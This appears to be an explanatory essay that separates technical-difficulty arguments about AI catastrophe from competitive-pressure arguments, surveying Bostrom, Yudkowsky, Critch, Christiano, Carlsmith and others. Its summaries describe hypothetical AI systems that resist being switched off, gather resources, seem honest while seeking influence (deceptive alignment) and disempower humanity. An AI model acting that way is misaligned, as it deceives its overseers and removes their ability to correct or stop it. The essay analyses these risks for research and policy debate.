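# Technical difficulty and competitive pressure in arguments about AI risk

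## What are the two claims, and how can they be told apart?

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction, usually rest on one of two claims or on both. The first is that safe systems may be very hard to build. The second is that somebody may build a dangerous system even after others have learned to build safe ones. Writers on AI risk often conflate the two, partly because the resulting disaster is the same, but the claims require different evidence and different remedies.

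In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight tells a story that illustrates the difference between the two claims. A careful person solves the extremely difficult problem of building an AI that would never hurt anyone or build another AI that could. A neighbour sees it, wants one too, and builds one sloppily. The neighbour's AI makes a weapon that kills everyone, including the careful builder.

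Dynomight grants that AI is dangerous by default and that a safe AI is possible, so the ending does not depend on the problem being too hard for engineers. Somebody had built a safe AI, but it protected no one from the neighbour's machine, and dynomight concludes that "figuring out how to build a safe AI is not enough". The obvious ways to stop the neighbour are regulation, secrecy about research, limits on hardware and mass surveillance. These have little to do with engineering, and dynomight suspects that they may be harder than building a safe AI.

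### The two claims

The *technical-difficulty claim* is that even careful builders may fail to make a highly capable AI system safe in the time they have. The *competitive-pressure claim* is that someone will build or use an unsafe system even when a safer one is possible, because the unsafe one is cheaper, faster or more capable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, discusses technical difficulty and competitive pressure under separate headings. Under gaps in scientific understanding, it notes that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended or explain why a system produces a particular output. Under market failures, it notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and that governments may face a similar trade-off when they doubt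 that other countries are taking comparable care. Progress on either problem would not by itself solve the other.

Both claims are in dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls the technical difficulty an open and hotly disputed issue, partly because no decisive evidence can exist until sufficiently capable systems do. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) states that the leading companies have yet to find a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. That describes current methods, and the problem could still be solved next year or never. On competition, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes how developers who all value safety can still accept risks that none of them wants, because each expects the others to move quickly.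 It adds that competition does not always reduce safety. Legal liability, agreements between developers and the commercial value of a reliable product can all encourage developers to make their systems safer.

### The basic terms

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A scheduling assistant told to clear Friday afternoon is aligned if it moves the meetings to the following week and misaligned if it deletes them. In a laboratory example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained a system to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had competently learned the wrong goal.

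Three kinds of AI system differ in how much they do for themselves. An *agent* takes actions in the world to reach goals. If a family asks it to arrange a holiday, it books the flights, pays for them and rebooks if the airline cancels. A *tool AI* shows people information or plans and leaves the acting to them, so it lays out three itineraries with prices and the family does the booking. An *oracle* only answers questions, such as whether the family needs a visa. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system near the oracle end of this range. It would be trained to explain events and estimate how probable each explanation is, rather than to pursue a goal as an agent is.

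*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chess programs already beat every human player, and a superintelligence would outperform people by a similar margin in engineering, law, persuasion and most other things.

A *race* is a contest in which each developer gains by being first and can move faster by spending less on safety. Two newspapers with the same scoop are in a race if each can print sooner by skipping the fact-check. The *safety cost*, which many writers call the alignment tax, is the money, time or capability a builder gives up by choosing the safer system. For the newspapers, the equivalent is the delay and expense of the fact-check. *Coordination* is agreement or enforcement that keeps several developers from building unsafe systems. The two editors would be coordinating if they agreed that neither would print before Monday.

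### Two tests

Two thought experiments help separate the parts of an argument by showing which claim it needs. They don't measure anything, and the names used for them here are not standard in the field.

- **The lone-builder test.** Imagine one careful builder with no rivals and ample time. Whatever risk remains is technical.
- **The known-recipe test.** Imagine that a working method for safe AI is public. Whatever risk remains comes from people not using it.

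By the lone-builder test, the deaths in Dynomight's story are not due to technical difficulty, because without the neighbour nobody dies, however hard the careful builder had to work. The known-recipe test gives a less clear answer, because the result depends on why the neighbour was sloppy. Suppose the careful builder posts the method online before the neighbour begins. If the neighbour didn't know how to make an AI safe, the instructions prevent the deaths. If following them takes an extra year, yields a slower machine, or needs more patience than the neighbour has, everyone may still die, and the competitive-pressure claim is about these cases. The neighbour is careless where a rival company would be ambitious, but an unsafe machine still takes less effort to build.

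Present-day systems already provide something close to the known-recipe test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, finds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It argues that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to adopt them. On AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, it judges the science comparatively mature, with adoption and common standards among the main obstacles. This evidence shows that people do not always use safety methods that work, though it does not show whether a recipe for superintelligence is within reach.

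Earlier versions of both thought experiments appear in *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. He writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turn out to work, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also says that human science could solve every problem on his long list if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

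The word "retries" matters for the lone-builder test because having no rivals gives a builder more time but not a second chance. Yudkowsky holds that the first serious mistake with a powerful enough system kills everyone, and that having to succeed at the first critical attempt would threaten humanity even with no deadline. Anyone who accepts this will expect the lone builder to be in grave danger, while someone who expects smaller, survivable failures to reveal the problems in time will expect the builder to succeed eventually. Much of the dispute over the technical-difficulty claim stems from this disagreement.

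The risk that remains in the known-recipe test depends on how much the recipe adds to the AI's cost or reduces its performance. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any other system that available technology allows. He argues that if builders can make AI that is both safe and efficient, they have dealt with the most serious concerns however badly society coordinates, since hardly anyone has a reason to choose the unsafe version. A recipe that works but makes the product much worse would still give people that reason. Good enough engineering could therefore solve both the technical problem and the competitive one, which is one reason not to treat the two claims as wholly independent.

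### Four possible worlds

Each of the two claims can be true or false, so there are four possible situations, each with its own typical way of going wrong. "Pressure" here means pressure to cut corners on safety.

| | Weak pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe AI is easy** | A builder with no reason to hurry overlooks a known precaution. | A developer who could have used the safe method releases an unsafe system to get ahead. |
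| **Safe AI is hard** | A careful builder takes its time, believes the system is safe, switches it on and is wrong. | Developers who know that the problem is unsolved release their systems anyway, for fear that a rival will do so first. |

Competitive pressure can be weak even if not every developer has good intentions. In one of Christiano's examples, a single, especially safety-conscious project does most of the development and keeps a large enough lead that it can use AI that is safe but inefficient. Competition can also favor safety when customers punish dangerous products. *Senses of alignment by default* describes five positions on the subject, one of which is that ordinary commercial incentives are strong enough to keep dangerously misaligned systems off the market. That view belongs near the top left of the table.

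The essay places what it calls intractable alignment at the opposite corner. This is the view that technical challenges combined with competitive pressures make a solution in time unlikely, unless governments drastically curb the development of more capable AI. The essay treats a position in between as the working hypothesis of most safety researchers, which is that alignment will not happen by default but is achievable with special effort. The table's sharp lines are a simplification because difficulty and pressure both come in degrees, and the incentive to break any agreement grows as safe systems become costlier relative to unsafe ones.

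### When the problem is relative speed

The phrase "in time" in the intractable view adds a third claim, that it is hard to build a safe system *before someone else builds an unsafe one*. This claim is about relative speed, and it is easily mistaken for either of the other two. It could be true even if alignment were only moderately difficult and every leading developer were scrupulous.

An exchange from September 2021 shows how hard it can be to tell the two claims apart. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a conversation with an invited and mostly anonymous group, one participant asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties. He answered "Technical difficulties", arguing that a handful of cooperating projects could do nothing to stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or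 two years later. A participant objected that this sounded like a coordination difficulty on a very large scale. Yudkowsky replied that he was not considering a humanity with a telepathic hivemind, and that the problem was technical relative to any remotely plausible level of coordination.

Another participant then restated the argument in a form that makes the disagreement easier to see. Let *N* be the number of years by which the nearest competitor trails the leader, and let *T* be the number of years it takes to build an aligned AGI, starting from the ability to build an unaligned one. The danger arises when

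*T* > *N*.

The participant put *N*, the leader's lead over the nearest rival, at less than two years. If *T*, the time the safety work takes, is three years and *N* is two, the leader runs out of time. Research that cuts *T* to one year would remove the problem, and so would a treaty that extends *N* to four. Yudkowsky took *N* as more or less fixed, so he called the problem technical. The objector thought humanity could in principle change *N*, and called it a coordination problem. Both descriptions fit the same inequality, and the two disagree about which number anyone can change. Evidence about one number alone will not settle whether the danger exists, because six months of safety work is too long if the nearest rival is three months behind, while ten years might be short enough with a lead of twenty.

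Both tests remove the danger this claim describes, which comes from relative speed. With no rivals, *N* has no limit and the deadline disappears. With a public recipe, *T* shrinks to the time it takes to follow it. Neither condition holds in the real world, so an argument whose conclusion fails under both tests may still be sound, but it is not an argument for either claim alone. This ambiguity also contributes to the charge that the case for AI risk is a motte-and-bailey, in which defenders swap a bold claim for a safer one when questioned.

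If Yudkowsky is right, competitors raise *T* as well as limiting *N*. In *AGI Ruin* he remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but that building one does not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. On his view, the first aligned system has to be powerful enough to prevent the others, a role dynomight calls an "AI guardian", and a system that powerful is much harder to align. A builder with no competitors could stop at something weak and harmless and count it a success.

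### Dangers that neither claim covers

Deliberate misuse is the most obvious risk that neither claim covers. Someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers needs an AI that does what its user intends, so the problem is not a failure of alignment, and the attacker may have no competitors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports steep growth in misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and sexual imagery. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misuse, misalignment and structural risks as common categories in the field. The technical-difficulty claim mostly concerns misalignment, while competitive pressure is one of several structural risks. The categories can overlap, since, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, someone could deliberately instruct an AI to undermine human control, and the result might look much like misalignment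 from the outside.

Concentration of power is a separate problem. In the lone-builder test, a single developer with no rivals, ample time and a perfectly obedient superintelligence has solved the alignment problem as defined above, but might also be able to dominate everyone else militarily and economically for as long as it liked. Reducing the number of developers may weaken the pressure to cut corners, but it may also make this danger worse.

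Harm can also arise from many systems together. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that alignment does not "compose", meaning that well-behaved parts can make a badly behaved whole. It cites, among other evidence, an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the company Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models. Organisations made up of several such agents met business goals more effectively than single agents did, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so a defender of the technical-difficulty claim can reply that better training of each agent might have prevented the result.

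The same paper includes an older example, from work by Ensign and colleagues on predictive policing, that is harder to answer in that way. Software sends more police to an area, the police there observe more crime, and the software uses those observations to send even more police. This can become a runaway feedback loop even when the police record crime accurately wherever they patrol. It can happen without a rival developer or a system with its own goals.

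## Which claim do the best-known arguments for AI risk make?

Most well-known arguments for AI risk include both technical and competitive steps, but they differ in how much they rely on each. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky rely mostly on technical difficulty, while the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Jan Kulveit rely mostly on competition. Paul Christiano and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith need both claims for their arguments, and Carlsmith combines them in a single premise.

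### Arguments that rest mainly on technical difficulty

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version of the technical argument. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a philosophical survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, explains two theses that the technical argument depends on. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any final goal can accompany any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent system need not have any goals that people value. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a wide variety of final goals. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems could still use money to hire assistants or buy computers to search for proofs.

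From there the argument takes four steps:

1. Builders create a superintelligent system whose final goal differs from what people want.
2. The system has reason to gather resources and to stop anyone switching it off, since both help it reach its goal.
3. Being far more capable than people, it succeeds.
4. People lose control of the resources they live on, and perhaps their lives.

None of these steps depends on there being a rival. A lone builder who cannot work out how to give a system the right goal is in danger no matter how much time they have, and a published method for doing so would block step 1. The argument is therefore technical by both tests.

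The two theses do not explain why anybody would switch such a system on. Bales and colleagues treat that as a separate question and offer several answers. Some people may not take the danger seriously. Competition may lead companies or governments to neglect safety. Or the system may look safe throughout development and become dangerous only after release, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Of these, only deceptive alignment could lead a careful developer with no competitors to release a dangerous system. Disbelief and competition could both persist even if someone published a method for building a safe one.

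Critics have attacked both theses. Müller and Cannon argue that a system intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be able to reflect on its goals, and would not keep an arbitrary one. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without giving up their goals. Goertzel's objection is harder to dismiss. He argues that human intentions and training methods will constrain the goals that future systems actually have, so a thesis about nearly all possible goals may have little bearing on them. Another objection, based on incentives, is that even a company that cares only about profit should invest in safety, because a catastrophe would be bad for business. The survey accepts this as reasonable in principle but gives a technical reply, that well-meaning companies may be unable to foresee the dangerous behaviour before release.

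The argument in *Superintelligence* also relies on a sudden jump in one system's capabilities, according to Tom Adamczewski, who in 2019 traced how arguments for AI risk had changed. Without the jump, it is much less clear that a single system could overpower everyone else, or that builders could not fix misalignment by trial and error. If progress is gradual, weaker misaligned systems should misbehave in ways that people notice. Anyone who still expects a catastrophe then has to explain why builders would carry on without fixing the fault, and competition is one obvious explanation. A Bostrom-style argument that assumes slower progress therefore needs more support from the claim about competitive pressure.

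Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a list of 43 numbered items, and more than half of them concern engineering. The central items make a connected argument about training and generalization. Builders cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Some problems may not appear until the system is highly capable. A weak system, for example, will not behave well to fool its programmers. Training a system on an exact target also does not make it pursue that target. Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, yet humans invented contraception. Builders also have no general way to check what goal a system has acquired, because they can observe only its behaviour.

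The chain ends with Yudkowsky's conclusion that capabilities will generalize further than alignment. He argues that training corrects a system's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but that nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits every training example and goes wrong elsewhere. His standard for success is also low, since he would accept a system that carried out one decisive task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

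All of this applies to a builder without rivals. Other items on the same list do not:

- **Builders cannot simply abstain.** Suitable chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If every leading developer held back, that would only delay the danger, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide (he and Nate Soares have since proposed a treaty to stop it).
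- **Builders cannot stop at a weak system.** As his remark about the sponge implies, somebody still has to stop the next developer. Yudkowsky calls this a *pivotal act*, and his illustration is destroying all the world's advanced AI chips. He offers it as a measure of the power required and does not recommend it.
- **Detecting a bad system is not enough.** Suppose researchers could read a model's internal workings and saw it planning murder. One company might then refuse to run it, and another would destroy the world two years later.

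These competitive items also make the technical ones harder to overcome. A builder cannot rehearse a pivotal act, since nobody can fail at it a thousand times unnoticed. The system's good behaviour must therefore carry over from training to a very different situation. The lone builder needs no pivotal act and could increase a system's abilities a little at a time. Yudkowsky would answer that abilities may increase abruptly and break many safeguards at once. According to one reply to his essay, many alignment researchers expect smaller disasters to come first, and on that view no single project has to save everyone with one act.

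### Arguments that rest mainly on competition

Critch tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is to blame. In the main one, the Production Web, technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that do not automate their decisions begin to fall behind, so they automate too. The most automated firms trade increasingly with one another, in mining, construction, utilities and robotics, until together they can operate without any outside input. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Eventually they use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

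Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or decline in importance. Critch calls this kind of development a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who performs each step. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. In the Production Web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. Aligning or shutting down one company's system would not stop it, because another company would take that company's place.

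Critch makes a similar point with a shorter story called Flash War. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other human officers follow public instructions to do so. The war is partly a technical accident, since more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But the policy of deterring threats with threats is also an essential cause, and Critch connects it to what Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) call *structural risk*. He locates the danger in the relationship between the countries, which distrust each other and have no way to calm a crisis. The war could not happen with only one country, but it might still happen if the method for building aligned AI were public, because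 a perfectly obedient system would carry out the order to retaliate.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the competitive argument from companies to culture and the state. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Consumers can buy coffee because many other people earn a living by growing, shipping and serving it, and consumers have money to spend because they too can do useful work. Labour has received around 60% of American national income for more than a century. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them.

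The argument has six steps:

1. Large social systems such as economies and states currently produce outcomes that people broadly want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line by deliberate acts, such as voting, and also simply by being needed as workers and thinkers.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
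5. Failure in one system spreads to others, for example when rich companies use their money to shape the law.
6. If the systems all drift in this way, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect events, which might end in extinction.

Competition enters at step 3. According to the paper, a company that insists on close human oversight will lose to one that lets AI decide, and those who resist the pressure will eventually be displaced by those who do not. Other incentives favour AI too. It can be copied for the cost of computing power, while human expertise takes years to train, and labour law makes people more expensive to employ. Firms and workers who expect automation may also stop investing in human skills before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues state that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient"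 to prevent the outcome.

The lone-builder test gives the wrong answer here if applied literally, because a single AI company with no rivals could still sell the same software to thousands of firms that compete with one another. The competition that matters is between users, so the test has to remove rival users as well as rival builders. The paper also uses "alignment" to mean how well any system, including an economy, satisfies what people want, so a society full of obedient machines could still be misaligned in that sense.

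The argument also includes a technical prediction, that AI labour will become too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee, and an assumption that the technology will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such accounts share, sometimes without stating it.

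### Christiano's objection to Critch

In comments on Critch's stories, Christiano argued that the Production Web depends on a failure of ordinary alignment, that of one system with its own user. He asked how the aim of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every firm's AI serves its own shareholders. An aligned firm, he argued, would also automate, trade and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would still spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted, including oxygen if that were running out. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive would not tell the board where things were heading. The original story partly supports him, because it describes the firms' true objectives as large, opaque networks that developers had tuned for productive business.

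Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition gradually reduces it. In his scenario, a company's board and its AI chief executive at first meet regularly to check that the AI is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all boards stopped doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Small imperfections also accumulate. If each of a million decisions had a 99.99% chance of preserving what people care about, the chance that all of them did would be practically zero.

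Christiano doubted that the pressure would be strong enough, because someone who cares about human welfare can still invest almost everything and spend only a little on keeping people safe and comfortable. He estimated that if the average owner saves 99% of income and a more humane owner saves 95%, the humane owner's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share falls by closer to a third, which strengthens his argument.) Critch accepted that supporting people costs little in the long run, but he worried that early on, groups that care only about power might quickly outcompete the rest, or that others might copy them to keep up.

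Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, agreed with Christiano. A few large powers hold a large share of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI industry, and he thought that aligned AI advisers would warn their leaders if humanity, including the leaders themselves, was heading for extinction. Those powers would then have both the motive and the strength to prevent it. He thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until humanity died out this century. He gave a takeover by a single AI or group at most about a 3% chance.

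Under the known-recipe test, Christiano's objection succeeds if the recipe produces systems that stay aligned at full speed, because boards then gain nothing by giving it up. If staying aligned requires slow meetings with people, firms abandon the recipe even though it is public. Critch and Christiano therefore disagree largely about how much speed firms must give up to keep systems aligned, which neither of them measured. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who compared the Production Web with a similar story by Christiano, thought the story would become implausible if either alignment or coordination succeeded. Critch agreed. He and Christiano came close to agreeing that the problem is that people may fail to cooperate on alignment, but they still disagreed about whether more researchers should work on alignment or on cooperation.

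The objection also applies to gradual disempowerment, but less strongly, because it assumes that people own the aligned systems. A worker who has lost a job and owns no shares has no AI chief executive to consult, and a government that no longer needs that worker's taxes may not listen. Kulveit and colleagues would add that companies growing rich from automation will lobby against attempts to slow it.

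### Arguments that need both claims

Christiano's own account of catastrophe, in *What failure looks like* (2019), has two parts. In the first, society becomes better at pursuing goals it can easily measure than goals it can't. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to observe. It is much harder to train an AI to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. He predicts that police forces will reduce reported crime, at first by preventing crime and eventually by suppressing complaints. People will correct such failures for a while, until the corrections become too complicated for anyone to manage without AI.

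The lack of a method for training AI on hard-to-measure goals is a technical problem, and competition makes it hard to pull back. Christiano writes that some states may "really put on the brakes" but will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. A builder with no competitors could leave decisions about hard-to-measure goals to humans. A publicly available method for training AI on such goals would also prevent the outcome, if it did not make the systems much less effective.

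The second part concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because doing what its trainers want is a good way to get it. If the trainers give more power to systems that seem honest, a dishonest system's best strategy is to seem honest. Such systems provide useful services for years, until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes several to fail at once. The failures spread, and people cannot recover control. Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. He considers it possible, though less likely, that training would produce them almost every time despite a determined effort to prevent it.

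Competition matters less in this second part. It helps explain why so much of society depends on these systems and why people delay expensive precautions until they have had a clear warning. But the systems could also deceive a developer with no competitors. Christiano says that if progress were very fast, essentially the same problems would arise within a single AI laboratory. He introduces both parts as what happens if nobody solves alignment.

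He gave competition a much larger role in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He called competitive pressure "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem, and guessed that without it the problem might be a third as large. He attributed that third to people's wish to be richer next year, so even it is not all technical difficulty. The lone-builder test assumes a patient builder, so it would remove some of that third as well. His position is consistent if technical difficulty makes haste dangerous and competition is the main cause of the haste.

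*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) presents its argument as six premises, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. The argument is about AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The percentages below are Carlsmith's original estimates.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Which claim it draws on |
|---|---|---|
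| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% | Neither |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | Partly competitive, since they may also simply be useful |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy. | 40% | Both |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth. | 65% | Mostly technical |
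| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | Both |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | Neither |

Because each figure is conditional on the premises before it, they can be multiplied:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This gives the estimate of roughly 5% that Carlsmith published in April 2021. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, which could result from very different changes to the premises. Doubling the probability of premise 3 to 80% brings the result to 10.3%, as does doubling that of premise 5. Treating premises 1 and 2 as certain brings it to 9.9% without any change in how hard alignment seems.

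Premise 3 combines the two claims. It concerns the relative difficulty of building two kinds of system, which is different from the claim that alignment is hard. Suppose an attractive but misaligned system takes one year to build and an aligned one takes five. The premise could be true even though a patient builder would succeed in five years. If both instead take fifty years, because any misaligned system built sooner misbehaves so obviously that nobody wants it, then alignment is extremely hard but the premise is false.

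The word "attractive" also covers two kinds of mistake. A builder may deploy a misaligned system because it has passed every test and seems safe. This is a technical failure, and it could happen to a builder with no competitors. Another builder may see the danger and deploy the system anyway because it is cheaper or ready sooner, which could happen even if everyone knew how to build an aligned one. Carlsmith's report treats deception and competition separately when it discusses deployment decisions, but its numbered premise combines them, so the single figure of 40% doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each.

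*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) includes the same comparison in its outline of the argument it goes on to criticize. Safe and useful goals seem hard to find, while goals that are useful for a time but eventually deadly seem easy to find. Grace's example is an AI told only to maximize a company's revenue, which might serve the company well until it had enough power to harm everyone else. She doubts that the market would favour such single-minded systems. She argues that their smaller misdeeds would annoy their owners long before they threatened the world, and that employers tend to prefer staff who follow rules over those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

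Later uses of Carlsmith's argument can omit the comparison. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches premise 3 with the claim that some capable systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals, though it notes that its claims are not identical to his. This claim is simpler and easier to test, but it leaves out whether an aligned alternative would have been harder to build and why anyone chose the misaligned system.

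### Earlier attempts to sort the arguments

Several writers have tried to separate the arguments for AI risk, usually along other lines. The AI researcher Richard Ngo did so after a 2019 conference at which he was struck by how varied people's reasons for concern were. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, lists six, and holds that a person could accept any one without the others:

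- A superintelligence that maximizes the wrong goal would seize control.
- Nobody knows how to make a system pursue a chosen goal, even a well-specified one.
- Developers who slow down to align ordinary, human-like AI will lose to those who do not, and its decisions will become too complex to correct.
- No human being can safely hold absolute power, so copying human values may not be enough.
- People may misuse AI or attack the systems that depend on it.
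- AI will have such large effects that guiding it is worthwhile even under great uncertainty.

The first two arguments are technical, and the last three mostly fall outside both claims. The third, which Ngo calls the prosaic alignment problem and credits to Christiano, combines economic pressure with the difficulty of supervising a superior mind, so someone who rejects it might doubt either part. Ngo regarded the variety of arguments as weak evidence against their quality, since people who keep a conclusion while changing their reasons for it may be rationalizing. He also credited Beth Barnes with the point that someone in the 1930s could have feared nuclear weapons for several unrelated reasons and been right to worry.

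Adamczewski classified the arguments by whether they depend on misalignment and whether they depend on a sudden jump in capability. He grouped the loss of human values through competition with misuse and war, as a risk unrelated to alignment. This separates the purely competitive argument well, but it obscures the role of competition in the gradual version of the misalignment argument. According to a summary of his work, it is unclear in that version why people would not fix the systems while they were still weak.

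A list by AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, comes closest to separating the two claims. One of its ten arguments is about competent agents with the wrong goals, and another is about competition that produces results nobody wants. The first starts from the premise that humans will build agents, and the list leaves open how far competition drives them to do so. Its counterargument to the second is that AI's effect on the world's many competitions could be good or bad.

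In "AI Survival Stories" (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. AI may reach a technical plateau before it becomes powerful enough to destroy us, people may ban the research, powerful systems may turn out to be aligned, or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous ones. The ban depends on coordination between countries. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that if discontented workers won a ban in Europe, the United States and China could continue the research, and any country that did so would expect faster growth.

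Their alignment story can fail because nobody finds a method or because people find one and do not use it. The authors' reasons for doubt are technical: AI systems may form goals that conflict with ours, they may seek power, and current alignment techniques have a poor record. Their simple model of a world with many superintelligent systems gives each system a probability *p* of being aligned, which depends both on whether a method exists and on how many builders use it. With a single system, humanity survives with probability *p*. With many, about a fraction *p* of them are aligned, and if the systems bargain peacefully, people end up with roughly that fraction of the world's resources. A cautious person would prefer the certain share to the gamble. The authors add that aligned systems may bargain badly if alignment has made them less capable.

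The table below classifies the main arguments by claim and gives an assumption that each needs and seldom defends at length.

| Argument | Main claim | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Technical difficulty | One system becomes dominant before anyone can correct its goals. |
| Yudkowsky on training and generalization | Technical difficulty | Builders cannot approach dangerous abilities in steps small enough to learn from survivable mistakes. |
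| Yudkowsky on abstaining and weak systems | Competitive pressure | No agreement can restrain every capable developer for long. |
| Critch, Production Web | Competitive pressure | Keeping AI aligned slows a firm enough to make it lose. |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk, as in Flash War | Competitive pressure | Rivals cannot build enough trust to remove the hair trigger. |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competitive pressure, mainly among users | People with obedient AI will not or cannot use it to protect their influence. |
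| *What failure looks like*, measurable goals | Both | People hand over important decisions before they can train AI on goals that are hard to measure. |
| *What failure looks like*, influence-seekers | Both, mostly technical | Training produces such systems often, and tests fail to expose them. |
| Carlsmith | Both, joined in premise 3 | Misaligned systems remain attractive enough for someone to deploy. |

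## How do debates slip from one claim to the other, and when is that a mistake?

The dispute over tool AI is the clearest case, because participants wrote down their reasons at each stage. In 2012 Yudkowsky criticised the idea mostly on technical grounds. Later writers also concluded that tool AI would not keep people safe, but on the grounds that somebody would build agents however safe the tools were. In 2024 a researcher complained that discussions of AI risk were passing off one argument as the other.

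### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why he would not recommend the institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals reasonably match what people want. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such a system above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He thought a different kind of system would be much safer.

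Karnofsky took Google Maps as his model. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The program has no goal of its own that it could advance by tricking the driver. Karnofsky saw no reason why a far more intelligent program could not work the same way.

In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would most increase some chosen quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays the calculation, along with the likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can leave out the instructions to act. People could then ask the tool for help with hard problems, including how to build a safe agent.

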